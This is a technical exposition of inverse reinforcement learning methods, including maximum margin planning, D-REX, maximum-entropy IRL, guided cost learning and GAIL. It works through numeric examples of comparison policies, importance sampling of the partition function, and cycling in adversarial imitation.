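Ordinary optimisation returns E, which adds no useful constraint to the max-margin loop. With the loss included, the planner returns A or B, the policies that come closest to beating the expert. The loss also solves the earlier problem of the margin falling to zero when the expert's own policy enters the comparison set. That policy has zero loss, so its constraint holds for any weights. A zero reward now incurs a penalty, because it gives the expert no lead over the other policies.

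After finding a policy π, the method moves the weights towards the expert's feature expectations and away from those of π:

w ← w − α(μ(π) − μ_E + λw),

where α is the step size. Starting from zero weights, with α = 1 and λ close to zero, the planner can return A and then B, which moves the weights to (−0.4, 0.6) and then to (0.2, 0.2). Each further pair of steps adds (0.2, 0.2) until the weights reach (5, 5), where the expert leads A and B by exactly 1. For any λ up to 0.02, (5, 5) is also the exact minimum, and a larger λ gives shorter weights in the same direction.

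The method discards each policy after the update and keeps only the weights, so it does not build up a comparison set. Ratliff and colleagues mention cutting-plane methods, which accumulate constraints, as an alternative.

The analyst chooses the loss, and that choice affects the estimated reward. If the true weights were (0.6, 0.4), A and E would be equally good, but a loss of 1 on A would push the estimate away from those weights. Maximum margin planning is therefore better suited to reproducing a teacher's choices than to finding the true reward. Ratliff and colleagues describe their aim as mimicking behaviour and make no claim about an underlying reward.

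The experiments covered path planning for outdoor robots. Each map was a grid of cells, and the planner could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. With one example path on a satellite image, the method learned to follow roads, and with a different path it learned to stay hidden among trees. Both behaviours carried over to a part of the map not used in training. In another test using laser data from a helicopter, the learned paths often matched the teacher's and kept to roads, away from buildings and grass.

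A classifier predicted the teacher's next move correctly about 70 to 85 per cent of the time but produced poor paths. A cost map learned from regions that a person had labelled as low-cost or high-cost also led to significantly worse paths. Neither alternative uses comparison policies, so the results support learning costs through a planner but do not show how much the added loss contributed. Testing that would require running the same method with ordinary best responses or random policies as the comparisons.

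### Adding noise to an imitator

Another way to get comparison policies is to copy the expert and make the copy progressively worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) do this with D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX trains a policy by behavioural cloning. At noise level ε, the agent takes the clone's action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action otherwise. D-REX records trajectories at several noise levels and ranks those with less noise above those with more.

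It then fits a neural network as the reward function. If R(τ) is the total predicted reward along trajectory τ, the model gives the probability that τ₁ ranks above τ₂ as

exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))).

Training maximizes these probabilities for the rankings that the noise levels imply. Reinforcement learning happens only once, after the reward is complete.

A ranking can provide more information than comparisons with the expert alone, because it also orders the alternatives. In the four-policy example, the weights that make E optimal fill one twelfth of the square of possible weights. Correctly ranking A above B would require w₁ > w₂ and halve that region. Brown and colleagues prove that a total ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best one. They also argue that seven random constraints like w₁ > w₂ would remove about 99 per cent of the wrong rewards,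 assuming that the rankings are true and that the constraints eliminate wrong rewards evenly. True rankings are unavailable, so they use noise levels as a substitute.

The experiments covered two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents, with one 1,000-step trajectory for each robot task and ten demonstrations for each game. D-REX generated 100 trajectories per task, using 20 noise levels for the robot tasks and five for the games. The table gives average scores under the true reward.

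| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX (standard deviation) | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 (1,574.2) | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 (96.1) | −115.9 | 85.2 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 (2,221.9) | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 94.7 (16.5) | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 247.9 (88.4) | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 14.0 | −9.5 (9.8) | 8.6 | −3.4 |
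| Q\*bert | 850.0 | 22,543.8 (7,434.1) | 1,013.8 | 737.5 |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 801.0 (4.4) | 530.0 | 554.0 |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 1,122.5 (501.2) | 426.5 | 364.8 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. A method that only matched the demonstrators, who were far from optimal, could not have done this. However, Brown and colleagues trained three agents on each learned reward and reported the one that scored best on the true reward. A user without the true reward could not choose an agent this way. The Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues also did not test a version that used best responses as comparisons.

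Noise is more likely to produce poor policies than strong rivals. Suppose a driver faces the four-way choice 100 times in a row, and the clone always picks E. The clone averages (0.6, 0.6) per choice. A fully random driver averages about (0.4, 0.4), and a single random trajectory is rarely more than 0.1 away from that on either feature. It is correct to rank the clone above the random driver, but the same ranking holds under weights of (1, 0), where A is much better than E. A random trajectory could rule out those weights only by choosing A far more often than is likely by chance. The fitting step might still find good weights, but these comparisons do not exclude the bad ones. A best response to (1, 0) would return A immediately, which would exclude them.

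D-REX also relies on the assumption that more noise makes the policy worse. Average scores fell almost steadily with noise in all nine tasks. Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a simplified proof in which each state has one best action and the clone chooses it with the same probability p everywhere. With many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is then about

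T(1 − p(1 − ε)).

For 1,000 steps and p = 0.7, this gives 300 mistakes without noise, 650 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. But some mistakes do more harm than others, and a clone stuck against a wall may do better with some random actions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that the assumption may fail in more complex domains.

Even a correct ranking leaves out how much worse each policy is. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that D-REX treats noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent the same as 0, 50 and 100 per cent. But a policy with 1 per cent noise may be almost as good as the clone. The paper's alternative, SSRR, estimates how performance falls as noise rises and uses that curve to train the reward. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023)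 describes the curve as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, with four parameters.

Adding noise cannot produce every kind of bad policy either, because at maximum noise the agent acts at random. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), which extends SSRR, notes that a policy that moves backward earns even less reward than a noisy one, and explores systematic ways to degrade a policy instead of adding noise.

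## How do maximum-entropy methods sample behaviour instead of listing policies?

The methods so far test the expert against individual policies, so a wrong reward function can pass if the policy that would rule it out is missing from the list. Maximum-entropy IRL instead compares the expert with all possible trajectories at once. It gives each trajectory a probability that rises with its reward, and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. These probabilities depend on a sum over all trajectories, which a computer can calculate exactly for small problems but has to estimate from a sample for large ones. Alternatives missing from the sample can then affect the result.

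### Every trajectory gets a share of the probability

Many different mixtures of policies can match an expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This distribution matches the expert's features and expresses no preference beyond that. If every action has a single certain outcome, it is

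P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over every trajectory τ.

Here f(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ, so w·f(τ) is the trajectory's reward. The partition function Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

In the four-policy example each policy produces one trajectory, so Z has four terms. The fitted weights depend on how well the expert does on average:

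| Expert's average features | Fitted weights | P(A) | P(B) | P(D) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1.34, 1.34) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | grow without limit | → 0 | → 0 | → 0 | → 1 |

The expert in the middle row is not optimal, and the exact inequalities would leave only the zero reward. Fitting the maximum-entropy model instead gives equal positive weights, which point in the right direction, with the shortfall modelled as noise. Random choice produces an average of (0.4, 0.4), so fitting the model to that average gives no preference.

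An expert who always picks E causes a different problem, because larger weights always fit better. The probability of E is 0.79 at weights (10, 10) and 0.96 at (20, 20). The analyst has to penalise large weights or stop the fitting early. The scale of the reward was a convention in the margin methods, but here it reflects how consistently the expert chooses.

### The gradient compares the expert with an average

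Let μ_E be the average features of the recorded trajectories. The average log-probability of the recordings is

L(w) = w·μ_E − ln Z(w).

Differentiating ln Z(w) gives the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) f(τ) divided by Z(w), which is the sum of P(τ)f(τ). The gradient is therefore

μ_E − the sum of P(τ)f(τ) over every τ,

or the expert's features minus the model's expected features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* still uses this model and gradient in 2026. For the expert who always picks E, the first step from zero weights moves along (0.6, 0.6) − (0.4, 0.4) = (0.2, 0.2).

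This gradient moves the weights away from every trajectory at once, in proportion to each trajectory's probability, whereas maximum margin planning moves them away from one policy at a time. When the gradient reaches zero, the model matches the expert's features, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's value applies.

Computing the partition function Z exactly also compares the expert with every other trajectory under a given reward. Since Z includes the best trajectory, ln Z is at least as large as the highest reward of any trajectory. The loss ln Z − w·μ_E is therefore at least as large as the violation, which is the gap between that highest reward and the expert's, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of trajectories. If the loss is small, no trajectory beats the expert by much. This guarantee no longer holds if the estimate of Z leaves out good trajectories.

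### When a computer can find the sum exactly

Listing trajectories is hopeless, since 100 moves with four actions allow about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming, which exploits the fact that trajectories passing through the same state share their continuations. Let Z(s) be the sum over all continuations from state s. Starting from Z(s) = 1 at the end, a backward pass computes

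Z(s) = the sum over actions of exp(R(s)) · Z(next state).

Each action's share of Z(s) is its probability in that state. A forward pass from the initial state then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its features and summing over states gives the model's expected features. On a 5 by 5 grid, the backward and forward passes each compute about 10,000 terms for 100 steps.

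Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, treating each of over 300,000 road segments as a state. They recorded 25 drivers for 12 weeks, described each route by 22 features such as road type and turns, and tested on 7,403 trips. The table compares each model's predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
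|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements are statistically significant, but the maximum-entropy model's lead over the action-by-action model is small. The action-by-action model chooses each action according to the best reward available afterwards. If there are three equally good routes and two share their first road, it gives those two a probability of 25 per cent each and the other 50 per cent, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

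Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every route, which was faster and limited routes that loop. They also approximated an unlimited horizon with a long fixed one. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an exact algorithm. In its experiments, this algorithm learned better rewards than the approximate ones, and it also ran on a large dataset of driver behaviour.

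When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain, and another earns 3 or −3 with equal probability. The sure action gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the gamble gets 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻³ ≈ 10.1, so the model takes the gamble 79 per cent of the time, although its average reward is 0.

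*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) attributes this bias to the entropy of the outcomes, which the agent does not control. Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. In the example, the causal model weights the actions by e¹ and e⁰, so it picks the sure one 73 per cent of the time. The causal and non-causal versions agree when outcomes are certain.

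Dynamic programming is infeasible when there are too many states to visit. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, and dividing each into only ten values gives 10¹⁴ states. Dynamic programming also needs the transition probabilities, which may be unknown when the arm pushes plates or pours almonds.

### Estimating the sum from a sample

Importance sampling estimates a sum over all trajectories from a few of them. Draw M trajectories from a sampling distribution q and compute

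Ẑ = (1/M) × the sum of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over the draws.

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for q producing some trajectories more often than others. If q gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, the average of Ẑ over many samples equals Z.

Suppose there are ten trajectories, one with an exponentiated reward of 9 and nine with 1, so that Z = 18. If we draw them uniformly, q(τ) = 0.1, so each draw of the best trajectory contributes 9/0.1 = 90 and each draw of any other contributes 1/0.1 = 10. Five draws all miss the best trajectory with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the estimate of Z is then 10. If one draw hits it, the estimate is (90 + 40)/5 = 26, and more hits push it higher. Every estimate from five draws is therefore off by at least 8, even though the average over all samples is exactly 18.

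The effect on the gradient is worse. Let the only feature be 1 for the best trajectory and 0 for the others, so the weight is ln 9 = 2.2. If the expert takes the best trajectory half the time, this weight is correct, because the model also gives it a probability of 9/18, and the true gradient is zero. The sampled gradient replaces the model's expected feature with a weighted average over the draws:

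| Times the best trajectory appears | Probability | Ẑ | Estimated expected feature | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 26 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 42 | 0.86 | −0.36 |

On average the estimated expected feature is about 0.30 instead of 0.5, so the gradient is biased even though Ẑ is not. The gradient usually raises a weight that was already right. If the analyst keeps the same five draws and they all miss, the weight grows without limit.

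A sample can also miss a trajectory that the expert never takes. In the four-policy example, suppose the sample consists of A, D and E and the expert always picks E. Weights of (0, 10) then appear to give E a probability of 0.995, but the probability is 0.018 when the sum includes B. The max-margin loop accepted the same false reward when its solver missed B.

### Sampling from a fixed policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use importance sampling to avoid needing the transition probabilities. They look for the distribution over trajectories that stays as close as possible to that of a baseline policy while matching the expert's features to within a tolerance. They measure closeness by relative entropy, also called KL divergence. The solution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

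D(τ) · U(τ) · exp(w·f(τ)),

where D(τ) is the probability of its transitions and U(τ) is the probability that the baseline policy would choose its actions. A trajectory recorded while following some policy π has probability D(τ)π(τ). Dividing one by the other removes D(τ), so the weight in the gradient is (U(τ)/π(τ)) · exp(w·f(τ)). The analyst can calculate this from the recorded actions alone, because the environment has already supplied the transitions. The model still favours gambles, since D(τ) remains part of the distribution that the method fits.

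Boularias and colleagues tested the method with only ten demonstrations per task. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, both it and the earlier maximum-entropy method with a learned transition model led to nearly optimal driving, though the earlier method had the advantage of a list of possible next states. On a 50 by 50 grid, where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, the new method needed only ten uniformly sampled trajectories to learn a reward similar to the expert's. The earlier method failed to learn the reward at the goal, mainly because its transition model was inaccurate.

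These results measure the quality of the learned rewards, since Boularias and colleagues computed the final policies with the true transition probabilities. The racetrack reward had just three features, so a random sample did not have to distinguish many possible rewards. A flexible reward function for a robot arm needs a more informative sample.

### Guided cost learning improves the sampler

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let the sampling policy improve along with the reward. They write the problem in terms of a cost, which is a negative reward, and represent the cost with a neural network. Each round does the following:

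1. Run the current policy and record a few trajectories.
2. Add them to all the trajectories from earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost with the importance-sampled gradient.
4. Improve the policy under the new cost, with a limit on how far it may move.

Guided cost learning improves the policy by one step per round instead of computing a full best response, and uses the same trajectories to improve the policy and to estimate the partition function. Adversarial imitation also alternates between policy and reward updates, but usually relies on trajectories from the newest policy.

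The policy must not become purely optimal. In the ten-trajectory case, a policy that always takes the best trajectory gives an estimate of 9 every time, half the true sum, because it never samples the other nine. Finn and colleagues therefore add a reward for entropy, which moves the policy towards the maximum-entropy distribution, the ideal distribution to sample from.

Since the kept trajectories come from many policies, the method divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by its average probability under those policies. Suppose an early policy draws the best trajectory with probability 0.1 and a later one draws it with probability 0.5. The average is 0.3, so each appearance contributes 30 instead of the 90 that dividing by 0.1 would give, which makes the estimate much steadier.

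Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the sample, which they found necessary with small batches because the objective often became unbounded otherwise. In the ten-trajectory case, if the sample lacks the expert's best trajectory, raising that trajectory's reward increases the expert's score without changing the estimated sum. If the sample includes it, the sum rises too. The probability with which the expert produced each demonstration is unknown, so they estimate it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

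They tested these choices on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from known distributions. When they used the demonstrations' true probabilities, the learned trajectories had a KL divergence of 231 from the true distribution, summed over 100 steps. When they estimated those probabilities instead, the divergence rose to 273. Dropping the importance weights gave the right average trajectory but far too much variation, and dropping the entropy term gave no variation.

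The main simulated tests were navigating around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. The cost networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. The baselines were relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, which samples near the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues extended both to use neural networks. Guided cost learning drew five trajectories per round and could generally learn more complex tasks than the baselines. Extra samples generally did not help the baselines, because these samples came from the same fixed distribution.

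People guided a real PR2 robot's arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of placing a plate in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. A plate placement succeeded if the plate was in the correct slot and intact. For pouring, the score was the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

| Task and cost function | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy kept | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the learned cost |
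|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple linear cost | 0% | 0% | – |

For the plate, guided cost learning used 90 sampled trajectories and relative entropy IRL used 100, so a larger sample does not explain the difference. Relative entropy IRL even started from a controller that roughly tracked the average demonstration. The last row shows that a better sampler cannot make up for a cost function that is too simple for the task.

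The original policy scored 84.7 per cent on the pouring task, but it had practised on the test position while the cost was still changing. A new policy trained afterwards with only the finished cost scored 34 per cent, so the original policy's success did not come from the finished cost alone. Finn and colleagues conclude that costs for complex robot skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. Keeping the policy is enough to imitate the expert, but it does not recover the expert's reward.

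Later methods keep the same arrangement. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and still calls the partition function the main computational challenge. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for language-model reasoning and estimates the partition function with importance-weighted samples from the policy being trained.

### Weight variance and missing trajectories

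The quality of the estimate depends on how well q covers the distribution P. *ProxPI* (2026), which uses importance sampling for robot control, gives the standard measure. The variance of the weights P(τ)/q(τ) equals the χ² divergence,

χ² = the sum of P(τ)²/q(τ), minus 1,

and K draws are worth about K/(1 + χ²) draws from P itself. This number is the effective sample size. A relative standard error of 10 per cent in Ẑ takes about 100χ² draws. In the ten-trajectory case, where P gives the best trajectory a probability of 0.5, different samplers compare as follows:

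| Probability that q gives the best trajectory | χ² | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform) | 1.78 | 178 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 0.5 (ideal) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.3 | 2,425 |

A sampler that almost always takes the best trajectory is much worse than a uniform one, because the nine ordinary trajectories in this example together hold half the probability. The best response is therefore a poor sampler by itself, even though it is the most useful addition to a comparison set.

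In practice the analyst does not know P, so they estimate the effective sample size from the draws' weights, dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. This estimate can be too high. If five uniform draws all miss the best trajectory, their weights are equal and the formula gives 5, the maximum for five draws. If one draw hits it, the formula gives 2. A low value is therefore a warning, but the sample may have missed important trajectories even when the value is high.

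Long trajectories make the weights more uneven. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), on training language models with old samples, explains that a trajectory's weight is a product of one ratio per step, so small differences compound. Suppose P picks one of two actions with probability 0.6 at each step and q picks it with probability 0.5. Each step multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.04. After 100 steps, 1 + χ² is about 50, so 100 draws from q have an effective sample size of about two.

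*TeamTR* (2026) measured the same effect with teams of three language-model agents solving mathematics problems. It reused recorded runs after some of the agents had changed. When one agent had changed, the effective sample size was 42 per cent of the batch. When two had changed, it was 18 per cent, and the largest weight was 312. *TeamTR* avoids the problem by collecting new runs after each change. Guided cost learning keeps its old trajectories, but it adds new ones and limits how far the policy moves in each round, which should reduce the effect.

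Drawing more samples may not be enough. In a test problem in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021), almost all the weight fell on the two draws with the largest weights when there were 100 or more dimensions, whatever the sample size. Capping large weights reduces the variance but introduces bias, as *Stable Asynchrony* notes. In the ten-trajectory case, capping the exponentiated reward at 3 would give the best trajectory a probability of 3/12 instead of 9/18, however many draws the analyst took.

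Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, work out how many samples any method needs. If χ² is finite, on the order of χ²/ε² samples are enough for a relative error of ε. If the analyst can bound only the KL divergence between the two distributions, the number needed can grow exponentially with that divergence divided by ε, and they prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. If q never produces the trajectories that P favours, no finite number of samples is enough.

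Their result for weighted averages is directly relevant to the IRL gradient, which has the same form. The sampler must cover both the trajectories that are probable under P and those that contribute most to the feature being averaged. If only a few of a driver's probable trajectories include a collision, a sample can estimate the partition function well but the average of the collision feature badly.

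Estimating the sum itself precisely may matter less. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which studies another way of training language models, found no clear advantage in estimating a partition function from 128 samples instead of 4. That method does not learn a reward from demonstrations, so the finding applies only loosely to IRL.

### Fourteen trajectories for a robot arm

A few well-chosen trajectories may be more useful than a careful estimate of the partition function. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses a maximum-entropy formula but generates each new trajectory by solving the control problem under the current cost. The method adds up the exponentiated rewards of the demonstration and the generated trajectories without dividing by sampling probabilities. The sum is therefore a soft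 comparison with a small set, in which the trajectories closest to beating the demonstration count most, rather than an estimate of the full partition function.

Mehrdad and colleagues acknowledge that a trajectory outside the set may be more probable than the demonstration. To limit this, their method accepts a change in the weights only if the trajectory the solver then produces is closer to the demonstration in features or cost. Otherwise, it tries a smaller change.

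They tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting four boxes. The method used 14 trajectories. One baseline used 20 trajectories sampled near the demonstration, and a second used 55, combining such samples with solver-generated trajectories. Under the true cost function, the learned movement had a cost of 8.6, compared with 8.9 for the second baseline and 7.6 for the demonstration. The first baseline never reached the target. An early cost estimate sent the arm straight through the boxes towards the target, which gave the method evidence about obstacles that small variations on the demonstration did not contain.

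The test was favourable in one respect, because the demonstration came from the same kind of solver and a cost built from the same features. When Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the target, the learned movement had twice the true cost of the optimal one, 365 compared with 183. But the learned movement avoided the boxes and the optimal one hit them, so the true cost, which they had tuned for the first layout, was poorly suited to the second.

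## What happens when only the newest policy is kept?

Many neural-network methods compare the expert only with the learner's latest policy. This saves memory and computation, but a reward fitted to the latest policy can favour behaviour that an earlier round had ruled out. Guided cost learning instead keeps every trajectory it has drawn, and Mehrdad and colleagues' method for the robot arm compared the demonstration with all 14 of its trajectories.

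With a linear reward, storing an old policy takes almost no memory, because its k feature expectations are enough to score it under any later reward estimate. A neural-network reward has no such summary, so scoring an old policy under a new reward requires keeping its trajectories and running the new network on every step. After 1,000 rounds, with 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps from each round, one pass over the data takes 50 million evaluations. Following a mixed policy also requires keeping the old policies themselves. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 versions would take up 14 terabytes.

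### One policy and one classifier

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduces GAIL, a method designed to avoid a different computation, the full reinforcement learning run that classical IRL needs each time the reward changes. GAIL improves a single policy a little in each round, so a list of all its policies would consist mostly of near-copies.

The output of GAIL's classifier, called the discriminator, is D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Each round does the following:

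1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Change the discriminator by one gradient step, so that it separates these trajectories better from the expert's.
3. Treat log D(s, a) as a cost, and change the policy by one step that lowers its expected cost.

Step 3 uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The next round uses new trajectories, so the discriminator is never trained on the old ones again.

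The discriminator tries to raise, and the policy tries to lower, the quantity

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where E_π and E_πE are averages over the learner's and the expert's behaviour, H(π) is the entropy of the policy's choices and λ is the weight on it. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the learner's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it visits a state-action pair, and let ρ_E be the expert's. A fully trained discriminator would output

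D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)).

With this discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when the measures match. D is then 1/2 at every state-action pair the expert visits, so all of these pairs have the same cost. If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the final discriminator therefore cannot be used to infer what the expert wants, much as the max-margin loop ended with a margin of zero.

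Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with expert trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, however many trajectories it had. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target.

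Two other baselines used the linear rewards of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. Like GAIL, they fitted the reward to the current policy only and used TRPO steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, both did worse than choosing actions at random. Since all three methods discarded their old policies, GAIL's advantage must come from its more flexible reward. GAIL's results still show that a method can do well on hard tasks without storing old policies for comparison.

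### The newest policy can lead the loop in circles

Suppose the expert in the four-policy example chooses A and B half the time each, which gives feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). The analyst subtracts the newest policy's feature expectations from the expert's and uses the result as the reward weights. The learner then switches to the policy that scores highest under those weights.

| Round | Newest policy | Weights | Value of A | Value of B | Best response |
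|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| 2 | B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | A |
| 3 | A | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |

Round 3 repeats round 1, so the loop never ends and the learner stays 0.707 away from the expert. D and E do not break the cycle because both score 0 under either set of weights. If the comparison set keeps both A and B, an even mixture of the two matches the expert after a single best response.

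A fully trained GAIL discriminator would make the learner alternate between A and B in the same way. If the learner always picks A, then D(A) is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 and D(B) is 0, so B has by far the lower cost. Once the learner switches to B, the two values swap and A has the lower cost.

The cycle occurs even if the expert always picks the same policy, E, at (0.6, 0.6). The weights are (−0.4, 0.6) when A is the newest policy and (0.6, −0.4) when B is. E scores 0.12 in both cases, while the best response scores 0.6, so the learner never tries E. The max-margin loop found E in its second round because it kept both A and B.

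### Averages, small steps and old samples

Averaging the policies afterwards solves the problem for the expert who varies. After any even number of rounds, the learner has followed A and B equally often, so a mixed policy that picks the policy from one of those rounds at random matches the expert exactly. Averaging does not help with the expert at E, because the loop never found the right policy. The average is again (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.14 away from that expert.

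The theory of no-regret learning explains the difference. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, apply it to a broad family of imitation methods, using the same kind of game as Syed and Schapire. MWAL's no-regret weights do almost as well on average as the best fixed weights in hindsight, but the reward here does much worse. In the run with the expert at E, its loss in each round is the new policy's lead over the expert, 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. Fixed weights of (0.5, 0.5) would have given a loss of −0.1 each round. The difference, called regret, stays at 0.58 per round however long the loop runs.

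Swamy and colleagues describe two safe arrangements. In the dual arrangement, the reward follows a no-regret rule and the learner computes a best response, as in MWAL. In the primal arrangement, the policy follows a no-regret rule, and the analyst refits the reward in each round to the newest policy alone. Copying the expert would give a gap of zero in every round, so a no-regret policy has an average gap close to zero, even though the analyst chooses each reward to make the gap as large as possible. The analyst can therefore safely discard old policies if the policy follows a no-regret rule.

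One way to do this is to take small policy steps. Suppose the learner starts from A and moves only a tenth of the way towards the best response in each round. With the expert at (0.5, 0.5), the probability of A falls from 1 to about 0.5 and then alternates between 0.47 and 0.53. The policy is now a running average of past best responses, so it retains information about earlier rounds that the comparison lacks.

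The steps have to be small enough for the problem. With the expert at E and steps of 0.1, the learner gets stuck between the same two values, and E is never the best response. With steps of 0.05, E becomes the best response after 13 rounds, and the learner then moves steadily towards it.

These runs refit the reward completely in each round. GAIL updates the discriminator by only one gradient step per round, so the reward lags behind the policy, and small steps can produce a slower cycle. Let p be the learner's probability of choosing A instead of B, let the reward weights be (v, −v), and let the expert again be at (0.5, 0.5). Each round lowers v by 0.2(p − 0.5) and then raises p by 0.2v. Starting from p = 0.9 and v = 0, p cycles between about 0.9 and 0.1 with a period of roughly 31 rounds and never settles. Its average over a full cycle is 0.5, so averaging would still work, but the final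 policy could have almost any p in that range.

Regularising each reward update damps the swings. If each round also shrinks v by 10 per cent before updating it, every swing is about 80 per cent smaller than the last. The reward no longer builds up enough momentum to carry the learner past the expert.

Another remedy is to replay samples from old policies when fitting the reward. Suppose the weights are the difference between the expert and the average of all past policies. With the expert at E, the weights after A and B are (0.1, 0.1), and the next best response is E. With the expert at (0.5, 0.5), the learner still switches between A and B, but the weights shrink, and the largest amount by which B beats the expert falls from 0.5 to 0.17 and then to 0.1.

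To stop the policy from jumping, Swamy and colleagues add an entropy bonus to the best response. They note that averaging all the policies would also work but can be inconvenient. The effect of the bonus depends on its size, τ. Suppose only A and B are available, the expert is at (0.5, 0.5), and the learner chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). With τ = 1, the probability of A goes from 1 to 0.27, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.53, and settles at 0.5, even if the reward uses only the newest policy. With τ = 0.1, it keeps jumping between almost 0 and almost 1. This example favors the entropy bonus because the expert's even split is also the most random choice possible.

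Swamy and colleagues prove that both arrangements find a nearly optimal policy for the game in finite-state problems where every policy is available. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the task, the required accuracy, and the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. If the learner's average gap per step is at most ε under every reward in the game, its total reward over T steps is at most 2Tε below the expert's. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because gradient steps on their parameters lack the same guarantee of low regret.

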